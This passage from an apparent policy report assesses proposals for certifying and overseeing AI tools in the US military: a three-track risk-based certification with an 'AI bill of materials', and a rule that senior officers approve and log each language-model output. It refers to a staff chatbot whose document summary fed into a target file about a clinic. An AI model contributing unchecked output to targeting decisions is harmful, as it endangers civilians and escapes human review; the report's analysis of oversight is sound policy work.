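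They describe their argument as conceptual, not experimental, and withhold the internal methods of their "Energetic Paradigm" as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot try the complete design. Shu's institute has the same name as the design, which is another reason to wait for an independent trial. The closest real test is the department's move away from Anthropic, which was still unfinished after six months. Even allowing for the litigation, the systems then in use plainly lacked replaceability.

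### Certifying by risk

Courtney wrote his framework for program managers and presented it at the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium. He found that approval to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer, so the services cannot currently meet the 30-day rule. The services also set different standards of evidence. If the Air Force has certified a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy may test it again from the beginning for its ships' turbines.

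He proposes a joint board with three review tracks. Low-risk office AI would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools that support intelligence, logistics and maintenance would get a 15-day review, in which one service builds on another's results. Targeting and other safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case.

Each model would also come with an "AI bill of materials". Its seven parts include the origins of the training and test data, the model's training history, any third-party components, the results of deliberate attacks, and the government's rights. This is the most direct attempt in any of the proposals to meet the board's second condition, access to information about how a system was made. It would work best as a contract requirement, since vendors will not disclose their data sources voluntarily. Courtney expects his demands for data rights and transparency to cause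 friction with some vendors.

The three tracks fit narrow tools well, but he puts chatbots and document summarization in the low-risk one. The staff assistant that wrote about the clinic was a chatbot summarizing documents. It was also an aid to intelligence analysis, which belongs in the 15-day track, and its output ended up in a target file. The board could correct this by assigning a track to each use and barring the open chat window from work in the higher two. Courtney suggests that GenAI.mil could speed approvals by authorizing the platform instead of each model, which would make that correction more urgent.

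He acknowledges the lack of cost estimates as a limitation. The services would have to supply testers for the board, and the department would have to pay for shared data systems and training. He expects the services to resist giving up their certification powers, and suggests returning those powers if the board misses its deadlines in its first 18 months. He reports no trial of the proposed framework.

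### Requiring an officer's approval

Naomi Solomon of Stanford University wants enforceable rules. In *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, she argues that language models operate in a "regulatory vacuum". That claim is too strong, given the toolkit and the memorandum behind it, but she is right that the principles lack enforceable requirements for language models.

Under her plan, no model could by itself start or approve the use of force, choose targets or change the rules of engagement. For strategic or crisis-sensitive work, a lieutenant colonel or higher-ranking officer, or a civilian equivalent, would approve each output before use and log the request, the output and a short reason. Propaganda and other influence material would need two levels of review. An oversight committee could inspect units without warning, suspend systems and investigate failures. The department would keep every output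 for at least five years.

These rules provide a named person who answers for the result and a record for investigators, so they restore much of the responsible principle and part of the traceable one. Storing the records would be cheap, but reviewing the outputs would take a lot of senior officers' time. If a headquarters produced 500 such outputs a day and each took ten minutes to review, it would need about ten officers working on review full time.

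Solomon wants every model in a military setting to be trained on vetted, pre-cleared and classified datasets. No general commercial model meets that standard, because vendors train them on enormous amounts of public text. The department would have to stop using these models and train its own from scratch, at great expense and probably with worse results. It would be far more practical to require vetted data only for what the department adds to a purchased model.

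Solomon does not report a trial of the approval rule, but a unit could soon test it with a willing colonel and practice summaries that contain planted errors. The rule would not have saved the clinic unless the approving officer had opened the June report.
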